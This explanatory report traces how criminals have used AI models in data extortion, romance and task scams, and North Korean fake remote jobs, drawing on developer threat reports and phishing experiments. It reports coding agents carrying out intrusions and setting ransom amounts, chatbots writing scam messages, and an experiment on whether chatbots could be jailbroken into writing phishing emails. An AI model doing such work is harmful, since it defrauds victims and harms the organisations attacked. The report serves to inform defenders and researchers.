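# Documented use of AI models in extortion and fraud operations

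## How extortion and fraud make money, and who sees AI used in them

Criminals use AI models to write scam messages, to build malicious software and, in cases reported since August 2025, to break into organisations and steal data for ransom. Most of what the public knows comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or agency describes malicious activity it has found and investigated. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published these reports since 2024 and Anthropic, which makes Claude, since 2025, usually after closing the accounts of the people involved. Security firms and police forces describe similar crimes from the victim's side.

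Many of these accounts contain little information about money. Investigators may know that a model wrote a convincing letter but not whether anyone paid or who collected the money. It helps to break each crime into steps, from choosing a victim to spending the proceeds, and to ask whether AI or a person carried out each step, or whether nobody has reported who did.

### The seven money steps

To make money from extortion or fraud, criminals choose a victim, gain access or trust, find what is worth money, set a demand, persuade the victim to pay, receive the payment, and make the money usable. These steps fit crimes that otherwise look quite different. In data extortion, criminals steal data and demand money not to publish or sell it, whether or not they also lock the victim's files. In a romance scam, someone poses as a romantic partner to win the victim's trust, then asks for money or an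 investment. In a fraudulent remote job, someone takes a job under a false identity and collects the salary.

In the table, an identity check is the proof of identity that banks, exchanges and employers require before they open an account or hire someone. A money mule is a person whose account receives and passes on criminal proceeds.

| Step | Data extortion | Romance scam | Fraudulent remote job |
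|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Pick a company with a weak point in its network | Message many people and keep those who answer | Apply to technology companies that hire remotely |
| Gaining access or trust | Log in with a stolen password | Chat for weeks as a false partner | Pass the interview and the identity check |
| Finding what is worth money | Search the databases for customer records | Learn about the victim's savings | Look for well-paid posts |
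| Setting the demand | Name a ransom the company can afford | Ask for a loan or suggest an investment | Accept the salary on offer |
| Persuading the victim to pay | Threaten to publish the data | Appeal to love or to hopes of profit | Deliver enough work to keep the job |
| Receiving the payment | Collect cryptocurrency | Take a transfer, often through a money mule | Draw wages through the payroll |
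| Making the money usable | Hide the trail and change the coins for cash | Move the money through further accounts | Send the wages on to whoever runs the scheme |

The three payers believe different things about the payment. An extorted company knows that a crime is under way and may pay to limit the damage. A romance victim thinks the transfer is a gift, a loan or an investment. An employer thinks it is buying labour, and often does get some. For the false employee, the middle steps almost disappear, because the labour market sets the price and the payroll department needs no persuading. The difficulty is in getting and keeping the job. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), North Korean operatives have gained and held jobs at technology companies, for wages meant to fund the country's weapons programmes.

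Extortion depends more on what the thieves find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that intruders typically go straight to the databases and look for customer data. If the victim supplies software to other companies, the thieves often use what they took to reach those customers as well, then threaten to leak everything at once. The older method is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the thieves can sell back the key. It is still common. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), from the EU police agency Europol, reports more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. But most groups now steal the data too, because companies have learned to cope with losing files but have much more trouble when those files are published.

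OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) divides scams into a shorter sequence of three stages: the ping (cold contact), the zing (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and the sting (taking money or valuable information). The stages describe the approach to the victim well, but they end when the victim pays, and criminals still have to move the money somewhere they can spend it.

### Who did the work before AI

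Few criminals carry out all seven steps themselves. They specialise and sell each other services, as they did before AI. Anthropic says that stealing data for sale and extortion predates AI, and so does reselling access.

A ransomware attack often starts with an initial access broker, who obtains a way into a company's network and sells it. A developer writes the encrypting software and runs a platform around it. Affiliates sign up to the platform, attack the victims and share each ransom with the administrators. The platform can also offer data-theft tools, a website for leaking stolen data, ransom negotiators and laundering channels, so affiliates can buy help with nearly every step. Europol reports that Qilin, a dominant ransomware family in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85 percent of the ransom, one of the highest shares on the market, and that access to the version the group LockBit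 released in September 2025 costs a little over €400. It also reports that another group, DragonForce, announced in August 2025 that it would analyse stolen data for affiliates and prepare call scripts and letters to pressure the victim, for a fee that can exceed 20 percent of the ransom.

A language model can sort stolen files and draft threatening letters, but criminals could already buy both services. Using a model for this work may add nothing new to the crime and still change who earns from it or how many victims one person can handle.

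Fraud depends on conversation, which takes staff. OpenAI banned a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, whose workers used ChatGPT both to write fraudulent content and to run the office. They used it to draw up schedules, draft internal announcements, manage the financial accounts, and assign desks and dormitory places. Some also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. Kurt (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Cambodian-linked ChatGPT scam network tied to crypto fraud*, reports that victims of labour trafficking were forced to work in such operations.

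Scam centres also have suppliers. Some marketers bring them victims through deceptive advertisements on large platforms. Other suppliers rent out phone numbers in bulk. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians whose number-rental service used equipment holding 40,000 SIM cards. Europol said the service had helped customers create more than 49 million online accounts. The last suppliers in the chain are launderers, including money mules, cryptocurrency mixers that pool many users' coins to hide where each came from, and desks that exchange cryptocurrency for cash.

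### Adviser, builder, operator

AI can take three roles in a crime: an adviser that answers questions and writes text, a builder that writes tools that people then run, and an operator that carries out steps itself.

The five state-linked hacking groups in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) mostly used AI as an adviser. They used it to translate technical papers, look up public information, look for errors in their code and do some basic scripting, and a person still had to act on every answer.

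Anthropic (2025) banned a malware developer who apparently could not have written or fixed core parts of the product, such as the encryption, without Claude. Closing such an account stops further development but doesn't affect copies that other people already have.

The operator role depends largely on the coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs code on a computer, reads the results and decides what to run next to reach a goal. With a plain chatbot, the user has to copy the code, run it and report any error message back. Programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write ordinary software. It takes instructions in everyday language and works in a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a machine. Anthropic found that in an intrusion the criminal often sets only a general goal, such as retrieving data from a list of targets, and leaves the model to examine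 each network, write and run the scripts, and summarise what it finds. Very often the criminal may not understand the victim's systems at all.

A model that talks to a romance-scam victim with nobody approving the messages is operating, because it carries out a step of the crime even though it doesn't break into anything. A model can also fill more than one role. One China-based studio used Claude both to build a network of deceptive dating apps and to conduct the conversations on them, while hired people took the live video calls.

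More autonomy does not mean more harm, since several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic described in 2026 came from operations in which a person directed every step. People also stayed heavily involved in the decisions that mattered most to them, which were choosing targets, turning the findings into money and reviewing the results. One exception was the August 2025 campaign against at least 17 organisations, in which Claude analysed stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to ask.

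### Where the evidence comes from

AI developers' reporting began with espionage on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published findings on five groups they linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published that May, covered political manipulation. Fraud takes up more room in the later reports. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), included deceptive employment schemes and a probable Cambodian task scam, and by that October the company had reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds. Anthropic's first report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), has March 2025 in its title but appeared on 23 April. Others followed in August and November 2025 and in September 2026, the last covering activity that the company disrupted between December 2025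 and August 2026. Google also published a threat tracker in 2026 on the covert copying of AI models, and in July 2026 Microsoft described a method of theft that Anthropic later found in a Russian espionage operation run with Claude. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, came out on 8 October.

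A model's developer has the prompts and outputs, so it is usually the only party that can prove which model a criminal used and for what. When the model acts as an adviser, the developer sees only questions and answers, and many of these look innocent because people often ask for help translating messages and repairing code. When the model acts as an operator, the developer sees much more, because the commands, the replies from the victim's computers and some of the stolen data all pass through the model. Scammers can also reveal the scam by pasting in messages from their targets and asking for the next reply, as OpenAI saw one Cambodian operation do.

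An AI developer often has to guess what happens off its platform. OpenAI wrote that it could not independently verify any off-platform activity by one malware developer. In its first report, Anthropic said it had not confirmed any real-world success for a job scam, a camera-hacking project or a novice's malware. Even a detailed case may not show whether anyone paid. Anthropic reported that one Russian-speaking actor had taken roughly 26 gigabytes of data from a victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale, but it reported no payment.

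A single developer may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that criminals use different models at different points in their work and combine them with ordinary websites and social media accounts. In the dating-app case, Claude wrote the personas' messages, a second company's model gave the hired workers suggested replies, and a third model made the pictures. No single conversation with Claude revealed the fraud, because the instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic's investigators needed the surrounding accounts and code to recognise it.

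Security firms examine the victim's machines, so they can often establish how the intruders got in, what they took and what the ransom note demanded. A firm hired by the victim may also learn whether the victim paid. But security firms rarely have the prompts that the intruders gave to an AI model. Sometimes an AI company can link accounts on its service to an attack that a security firm has investigated. In October 2025 OpenAI matched a group of Korean-language accounts to a campaign against diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had already described, but found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in that campaign. The link was firmer in a second case, where someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up credentials or money, or into running malware.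 Both cases concern suspected espionage, but extortion cases present the same difficulty, because evidence that a criminal used ChatGPT and attacked a company does not establish that ChatGPT had a part in the attack.

Police and courts have their best evidence on the last two steps, which developers see least. Investigators can seize servers, freeze accounts, question suspects and follow payments. When Swiss and German police shut down the mixing service Cryptomixer in November 2025, they confiscated more than 12 terabytes of data and over €25 million in cryptocurrency. Europol lists cryptocurrencies designed to resist tracing, exchanges in lightly regulated countries, and hosting companies that ignore takedown requests as obstacles to investigators. An arrest alone also does not show what a chatbot contributed. Europol credits intelligence from industry for its statement that fraudsters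 often rely on public models with the safeguards removed, so police and company evidence on this point are not independent.

Nobody can tell from the cases developers publish how often AI is used in extortion or fraud. A developer can only report people it has caught using its own models, and it publishes only a selection of those cases. Criminals who run freely downloadable models on their own machines don't appear in any company's logs. Anthropic chose its first examples because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, and considered them representative of wider patterns. By contrast, it said its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified so far.

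Selection probably also explains some of the difference in tone between the two companies. In October 2025 OpenAI found no new tactics in its hacking cases and described most of its scammers as fitting AI into existing methods. Two months earlier Anthropic had called its main extortion case a fundamental shift in how far criminals can scale their attacks. The difference is partly that OpenAI was addressing whether the methods were new, while Anthropic was addressing how much a single person can get done. Their views on methods are close. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that the attacks were familiar and that what had changed was the cost of the labour behind them.

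## 2024 to 2025: phishing and scam messages written with AI

Scammers who work by message need a lot of ordinary writing, often in languages they do not speak, and chatbots could supply it early on. OpenAI said in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was useful for some parts of social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information), such as drafting phishing emails. A Reuters investigation of chatbots and fraud, reprinted in the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2025), reports that one tester had used GPT-4 to draft targeted emails to a company's employees. By 2025 OpenAI was catching organised scammers who used ChatGPT in similar ways, and researchers had begun to measure how often people fall for AI-written messages.

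### OpenAI's scam cases of 2025

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) covers two scams that appeared to come from Cambodia. In one, Chinese-speaking scammers posed as young women to draw men into a romance and then into a fake investment. They favoured men who seemed to be over 40, often in the medical professions, and frequently replied to posts about golf, some of them months or years old. They used ChatGPT to write these public replies, which often ended in a question so that the man would answer. The scammers had copied at least some of the women's pictures from real models and influencers.

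More often, the scammers used ChatGPT to translate a target's messages into Chinese and their own replies into Japanese or English. Sometimes they asked for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman. To guide the model, they supplied a persona, a false identity with a name, pictures and a history that usually included a sideline in online investment.

Within a few days the "woman" would suggest moving to a more private messaging app. She sent affectionate messages, then boasted about money made in cryptocurrency, gold or foreign exchange on the advice of a relative in finance. She offered to guide the man through his first investment, which meant transferring money into a trading app. If he tried to withdraw his "profits", there was always an excuse, such as a fee he had to pay first.

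Many of these attempts failed. Some targets said it was a scam, and some of the public comments got no response. Other conversations mentioned single transactions worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not see whether the money was transferred, but thought the conversations suggested that the scammers had defrauded at least some of the men.

The second Cambodian operation ran a task scam, in which the victim takes an easy, well-paid online job and then has to pay to collect the wages. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate chat messages between Urdu and English, and occasionally to proofread websites that imitated luxury brands. They posed as a "recruiter", who advertised remote work (in one example, at $300 a day for a few hours), and a "mentor", who taught recruits to post five-star reviews. Recruits posted 25 to 35 reviews a day and saw their earnings rise on screen. To withdraw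 any money, they had to pay an "activation fee", which the mentor told them to borrow from friends or family if necessary. OpenAI thought few targets got this far, because many were sceptical or stopped answering, but some conversations and online reports suggested that at least some victims had paid.

In June OpenAI described another task scam, again probably from Cambodia, and named it Wrong Number because one of its text messages reached an OpenAI investigator. The operators used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and other languages, mainly English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. Their supposed companies ranged from stock trading to scooter rental. One offer promised more than $5 for a single TikTok like, although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes.

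ChatGPT wrote only some of the Wrong Number messages. It produced some of the first texts, and at least once a user asked it for a whole conversation in which several personas compared their earnings. The follow-up greetings on WhatsApp and similar apps apparently came from elsewhere. These were routine and suited any target, so the scammers could reuse them. They needed a model once people began to answer, because every answer was different.

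Wrong Number also provides the best evidence of losses among OpenAI's 2025 scam cases, because some of the "employees" were demanding refunds. New recruits could have to pay a deposit of several hundred dollars, and one message told its recipient to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and send it to an unnamed "merchant". OpenAI did not give a total for the losses. Public reports suggested that some of these companies used the joining fees to pay earlier recruits just enough to keep them working, which might explain why real users defended the companies on social media.

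The scam networks in the October report probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Apart from the Myanmar scam centre that ran its office with ChatGPT, the main cases involved fake investment firms. One Cambodian group had the model write detailed biographies for fictitious investment experts and employees, then write social media messages in their voices. Another sent texts in bulk to US phone numbers, inviting people to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled a real investment firm's. A newcomer would find half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had produced the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in one block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers generated messages blaming a competitor for reporting them falsely.

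A Nigerian operation used ChatGPT more as an adviser. Its members asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media advertising, and had the model check their proposed adverts against a platform's published rules. Of the 2025 scam cases, this one comes closest to AI helping to choose victims. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a separate page presenting the October cases, does not mention any victim paying.

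Three former forced labourers in scam compounds described the same uses to Reuters, saying they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and compose credible answers to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand before he got out in April 2025. He called ChatGPT the AI tool scammers use most. Three accounts are too few to show how common such use was, but they do not depend on what OpenAI managed to detect.

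### Old methods with AI added

OpenAI judged, under the heading "Old tricks, AI tools", that most scammers were fitting AI into existing methods. It added that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to save effort and work on a larger scale. The cases support this. A romance scam or a fake job offer deceives the victim in the same way whether a person or a model translates the messages, and the scammers still needed phone numbers, messaging accounts, websites and somewhere to receive the money.

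A scam centre that becomes able to work in Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole can reach new victims with an old method. Machine translation existed before ChatGPT, so some of that reach was already available. OpenAI did not estimate how many more people the scammers contacted, or how many more paid, as a result of using ChatGPT.

People also use ChatGPT to check whether a message is a scam, which OpenAI said happens millions of times a month. For every operation in its October report, the company said it had seen the model help someone correctly identify the scam and advise them on what to do. It estimated that people use ChatGPT up to three times more often to identify scams than to commit them.

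That ratio is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not explain how it made the estimate and can only count the scam use it recognises. The two uses also differ in their effects. A person who pastes in a text message to check it may save one bank account, while a scammer may send a message written by ChatGPT to thousands of people. The figure shows that a model can be useful to the people scammers target, but not that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists.

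State-linked hackers used the model for phishing in a similar way. In October OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts whose users drafted polite emails from supposed academics and conference staff, in Chinese, English and Japanese. They adjusted the tone and regional vocabulary with some care but left implausible contact details in the signatures. In OpenAI's view, they gained fluency and speed. They also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, to find targets on the web and write to each one automatically. OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead, but by then researchers had shown that such a system could work.

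### Experiments on whether AI-written phishing works

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built for spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one recipient. Given a person's name, affiliation and field, the tool searched the web for two to five useful sources, wrote a profile of the person, then wrote and sent an email tailored to that profile. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of targets and described the wrong person for 4 percent.

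The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked the emailed link.

| Group | What the recipient got | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A generic message adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Human experts | One message by experts, offering research work to students of any subject | 54% |
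| AI alone | An individual message based on the tool's profile | 54% |
| AI with a human check | The same, with a person able to correct the profile or the text | 56% |

In groups this small, one extra click changes the rate by about four percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relevant emails draw more clicks than a generic one, but not enough to rank the three kinds of relevant email. Among people who explained their reaction, about 40 percent in the two AI groups said the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 percent in the experts' group.

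The larger difference was in cost. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, they needed about 34 minutes for each. The tool did it for roughly four cents. To estimate what this might be worth to a criminal, they multiplied three numbers:

expected income per email = *m* × *p* × *q*

Here *m* is the money from one successful fraud, *p* is the chance that the recipient clicks, and *q* is the chance that a click turns into money. The researchers took *m* as $136, from industry estimates, and *p* from the experiment. Nobody had a credible figure for *q*, so they used one from legitimate marketing, where a median of 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a sale. An AI-written email then brings in about $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72, and an expert's email brings in almost exactly the same. The estimate allows one minute of human time for the AI email and thirty for the expert's,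 so after subtracting an average US wage, the result is a profit of about $66 an hour with AI and a loss of about $31 an hour without it.

The researchers also estimated the cost of building the tool at 260 hours of work, or about $16,000. At Russian wage levels, a criminal would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that cost. The researchers concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets larger audiences.

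These calculations probably overstate AI's advantage. The estimate counts thirty minutes of work for each expert email, but in the experiment a single expert email went to the whole group, so the work came to little more than a minute per person. The researchers argue that one message would do worse on a larger and more varied group, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, and said that this makes all their profit figures too high.

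The result depends most on *q*, the share of clicks that produce money, which nobody measured. If *q* is 0.6 percent, the criminal needs about 54,000 targets to break even, but if it is 7.9 percent, fewer than 2,900 are enough. In an actual fraud, someone who clicks still has to believe the page that opens and type in a password or card number, and their bank has to let the payment through. Heiding and colleagues listed what happens after the click as a subject for future work.

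In a second experiment, Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters to send AI-written phishing emails to older people, a group that fraudsters often target (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). The 108 volunteers came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Reporters chose the nine emails that seemed most likely to deceive from several dozen written by five chatbots, and each volunteer received one to three of them. Twelve volunteers, or 11 percent, clicked. No money or banking information changed hands, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

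For comparison, the reporters cited Proofpoint, a security firm whose clients send their own employees test scam emails. Of the millions they sent in 2024, 5.8 percent fooled the recipient. That figure is a share of emails, while the experiment's 11 percent is a share of people, so comparing them does not show that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The older volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or about 4.5 percent. Employees and retired volunteers are also not very comparable, and without a group that received emails written by people, the experiment cannot show how AI affected the success rate.

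Choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised the rate, which a criminal gang would also try to do. Telling people that they were in a study of emails may have lowered it by making them more careful. Reuters also warned against using the results to compare the five chatbots, which the experiment was not designed to do.

Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, was among those who clicked on an email about a discount programme, though he said he did not need it. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details to a real scam that asked for a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. In an experiment that counted clicks, that fraud would have been recorded as a success, even though the criminals got no money.

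The gap between 54 percent in one experiment and 4.5 percent of emails in the other suggests that neither is a general success rate for AI-written phishing. The university volunteers got a message about their own field, at an address they had just given to researchers, while the older volunteers got general offers that a scammer might send to anyone. How well an email fits its reader probably matters more than whether AI wrote it.

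### Microsoft's 54 percent

The university figures reached a much wider audience in October 2025, apparently without those readers knowing where they came from. A summary of Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2025), the company's annual review of cybercrime, gives a click rate of 54 percent for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12 percent for "standard attempts", which Microsoft calls a 4.5-fold increase. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which announced the review, says it covers trends from July 2024 to June 2025. A reader could easily assume that Microsoft had measured the click rates across its customers' email during that year.

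The two percentages in Microsoft's review almost certainly come from the experiment with 101 volunteers. Both match figures in the study, as does the review's claim, quoted in PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The study also appeared in December 2024, within the period the review covers. The review's reference list does not link to the study, so the matching numbers are the main evidence.

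If that is the source, the "standard attempts" are one generic message, adapted from spam, that went to about 25 people. The 4.5 figure comes from comparing that message with a tailored email. PC Gamer's full headline said that people fall for AI phishing 4.5 times more often than for "human ones", but the human experts in the experiment did as well as the AI.

Companies' security teams cannot easily measure how much phishing is written with AI, because a blocked email seldom shows who or what wrote it. Lawrence Zelvin, head of the cyberfraud unit at the North American bank BMO, told Reuters that the bank blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees each month. He said he was convinced that criminals were using AI to produce them faster and better. He may be right, but the number of blocked emails does not establish it.

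Research in 2026 has continued to focus on personal details. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) evaluates the personalised pretexts that language models invent for phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses models to write emails based on people's public social media posts. In its user study, one group rated how suspicious three of these emails seemed, and another group rated three real phishing emails. Each group also rated two harmless emails. The researchers used ratings because sending the AI-written emails to the people they were written for would raise serious ethical problems. This design can show whether AI-written emails look more convincing than real phishing emails. It doesn't measure clicks or money lost, so it cannot confirm or correct the 54 percent figure.

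### Which money steps AI had taken over

In the scams OpenAI reported in 2025, scammers used AI mainly to win victims' trust and persuade them to pay, two of the seven money steps.

| Step | What AI did | What people did, or what remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Advised one group on advertising to wealthy people | Scammers sent texts in bulk and replied to likely men on social media |
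| Gaining access or trust | Wrote personas, comments and job offers; translated conversations | Scammers ran the accounts and supplied the pictures |
| Finding what is worth money | No use reported | OpenAI did not report how scammers judged what a victim could pay |
| Setting the demand | Worded or translated requests for fees and deposits | OpenAI did not report who chose the amounts |
| Persuading the victim to pay | Wrote and translated promises, pressure and excuses | Scammers steered the conversation |
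| Receiving the payment | No use reported | Victims had to pay into fake trading apps or send cryptocurrency; who held the accounts is unknown |
| Making the money usable | No use reported | Unknown |

Even in the two steps where AI did the most, it usually wrote or translated what a scammer asked for, and the scammer decided how to use it. This is the adviser role, which is much less autonomous than a scam in which the model holds the conversation by itself. The university experiment had gone further by the end of 2024, since its tool researched each person, wrote the email and sent it without anyone approving the text. But the tool stopped once the recipient clicked, so a criminal who copied it would still have needed a way to turn the click into a payment and an account to receive it.

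## 2024 to 2026: fraudulent remote jobs held with AI

North Korea's IT workers take remote jobs under false identities, do enough work to keep them, and pass most of the pay to their government. Unlike romance or task scammers, they don't have to talk a victim into sending each payment. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both banned accounts that appeared to belong to such workers, who were using chatbots to write résumés, answer interview questions and produce code for their employers.

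### From a false identity to a salary

Many of the workers live in North Korea, China and Russia, and others in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued together in July. Paying them can break the law in the United States, Japan and South Korea, so they pose as citizens of other countries. Some forge identity documents, and others use a real person's documents, which the owner may have lent for a fee or may not know are being used.

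Once a company hires the false applicant, it usually posts a laptop to the address on the application. Someone there plugs it in and keeps it online, and the worker controls it from abroad. A home that holds many of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The employer often pays the wages into the bank account of a third person, who keeps a fee and sends on the rest. North Korea's government receives an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public warning from October.

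According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US Treasury said the scheme earned nearly $800 million in 2024. The court cases described below involve far smaller sums, so the total depends on government estimates rather than traced money.

The worker has to persuade the employer only once, to get the job offer. After that, the employer owes wages and pays them every month unless someone stops the payments. In exchange, the worker has to keep supplying real software, and Anthropic found that most of the AI use was for this work.

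### What Claude did in each phase

Anthropic found many of these accounts in 2025 by starting from public reports about the scheme and adding information that other organisations shared privately. It divided the work into four phases.

In the first, the workers built a persona. They had Claude write professional backgrounds, project histories and a consistent career story, and they asked it about cultural details the persona would know. Anthropic illustrates this with simulated prompts that it wrote to resemble the real ones. In one, the user asks whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science. Another contains a résumé entry for a master's degree from that university.

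The second phase was the job hunt. Claude tailored résumés to particular job descriptions, wrote cover letters and prepared answers to technical questions. It also helped applicants while they took coding tests.

Anthropic judged that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with the third phase, keeping the job. The workers had to deliver code, respond to code reviews and take part in team conversations, and they used Claude for all three.

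Anthropic describes no use of Claude in the fourth phase, revenue. It cites FBI assessments that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and infers that each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once. Anthropic did not count how many jobs any worker held, with or without AI.

Anthropic also sorted the activity by type. Frontend development, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see and click on, made up 61 percent. General programming and scripting made up 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent, and backend development, which covers servers and databases, 3 percent. Programming therefore comes to 90 percent, somewhat more than the 80 percent consistent with employment. Some of the code may have been for hiring tests or sample projects, but Anthropic does not explain the difference. The breakdown also has no category for résumés or messages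 to colleagues, although Anthropic describes both.

Claude acted mainly as an adviser, and most of what it produced for these workers was ordinary software for a company that wanted it.

### How far the workers depend on AI

Anthropic said its most striking finding was the workers' "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles". It said they did not appear able to write code, fix errors or even communicate professionally without Claude.

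Some of the simulated prompts suggest users who lacked the knowledge their jobs required. One user asks how to use Outlook, another pastes in a standard database address and asks what it means, and a third asks what a colleague meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". But a competent engineer might well ask a chatbot another user's question, which is how to set up a data-streaming system on a cluster of servers.

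Anthropic's prompt logs include only what workers asked Claude, not the errors they fixed alone or the help they got from colleagues or another company's model. The evidence that they succeeded in their jobs also comes partly from public reporting, which Anthropic relied on for its statement that they were holding positions at Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest US companies by revenue). Their performance after the bans would be a better test. If they could not function without Claude, some should have failed at work soon afterwards, but Anthropic does not report whether any did.

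The governments behind the July 2026 alert instead write that North Korean IT workers "often possess high-level skills", though they also warn that the workers use AI to hide their identities and expand their activities. They don't present evidence for the skills either. Anthropic agrees that earlier workers were highly skilled, with years of training at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, but argues that AI has removed the limit this training put on how many workers North Korea could send out.

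Both descriptions could be accurate, because the workers operate in teams and do different jobs. An independent researcher got himself invited into the chat workspaces of one such team, which had members in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian. McKenzie (2026) recounts in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* that the team was divided into "callers", who were chosen for their spoken English and attended interviews and client meetings, and "developers", who did the technical work. One new caller, known as Jasmine, had no technical skills and had never been to an interview, but within days the team had her meet a client's chief executive.

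If Jasmine had asked Claude to explain a piece of code, Anthropic could have correctly concluded that she couldn't program, even though her team could. But one man on the team was billing a client for work on a login product while telling colleagues that he had no experience with it. McKenzie also found that the team had used ChatGPT to write a persona's whole biography, including a timed five-minute introduction for interviews.

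The FBI reported in October 2026 that North Korean workers increasingly get a job at a Western company and then pay a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, a fraction of the salary to do it. They would have little reason to pay freelancers if a chatbot could do everything these jobs require. But they may also have more jobs than they can handle, which would fit the FBI's view that they use paid helpers partly to hold more positions at once.

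Anthropic's evidence shows that some workers ask AI for help with tasks they should have learned in the careers they claim to have had, but not that the workforce as a whole would be helpless without AI.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft found

OpenAI reported in February 2025, six months before Anthropic, that it had banned dozens of similar accounts. It could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, but their behaviour matched a scheme that Microsoft and Google had publicly described as potentially connected to North Korea.

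These users, too, had the model write résumés and cover letters, answer interview questions and do the work once they appeared to have been hired. OpenAI also saw activity missing from Anthropic's account. The users created personas to act as referees for the false applicants. They wrote social media posts to recruit real people who would receive laptops at home or lend their identities for background checks. They also asked for cover stories to explain odd behaviour at work, such as avoiding video calls or logging in from the wrong country.

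By June 2025 the work had become more automated. OpenAI described scripts that repeatedly called the model to produce résumés tailored to particular jobs, each with a consistent work history, education and references. It distinguished core operators from probable contractors. The operators ran this system and researched how to set up the laptops, while the contractors filled in applications and messaged the operators about their pay. Some of the people posing as applicants seemed to be in Africa. In both reports OpenAI said it could not independently assess how well the schemes had worked.

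Of the two companies' 2025 cases, the automated résumés come closest to AI choosing an employer. A team that can tailor a résumé to every vacancy has less need to choose, because it can apply for all of them. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the security firm Huntress found the applicants had also begun applying for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing by September 2026.

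Microsoft's code name for the North Korean IT workers is Jasper Sleet. In October 2026, the company rated the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption (Microsoft, *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft*, 2026). Jasper Sleet was one of three groups at the top stage, which means that AI is part of its whole workflow (IntelFusions, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations*, 2026). Microsoft still judged that people direct the operations. The rating measures how widely a group uses AI, and a group could use AI throughout its work but earn only a little extra money from it.

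### Altered faces and hired stand-ins

The interview is an employer's best chance to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI saw workers use ChatGPT to write answers to interview questions in real time, based on the résumé of the persona they were using. It had not seen them use its speech-to-speech tools, which reply aloud to spoken questions, so in those cases a person presumably still did the talking. People using some of the accounts in OpenAI's June report had also researched video software that might help them get past identity checks on live calls.

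Workers have also disguised their faces. The governments' July 2026 alert tells employers to watch for video that looks manipulated or artificially generated. According to an NBC News investigation, summarised in Korean in 홍's *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (2026), workers used AI filters to hide their identity in video interviews. Some companies responded by asking candidates to move in various ways on camera, which can expose a filter, or to criticise North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) mentions one version of the second test, asking the candidate to call him a pig.

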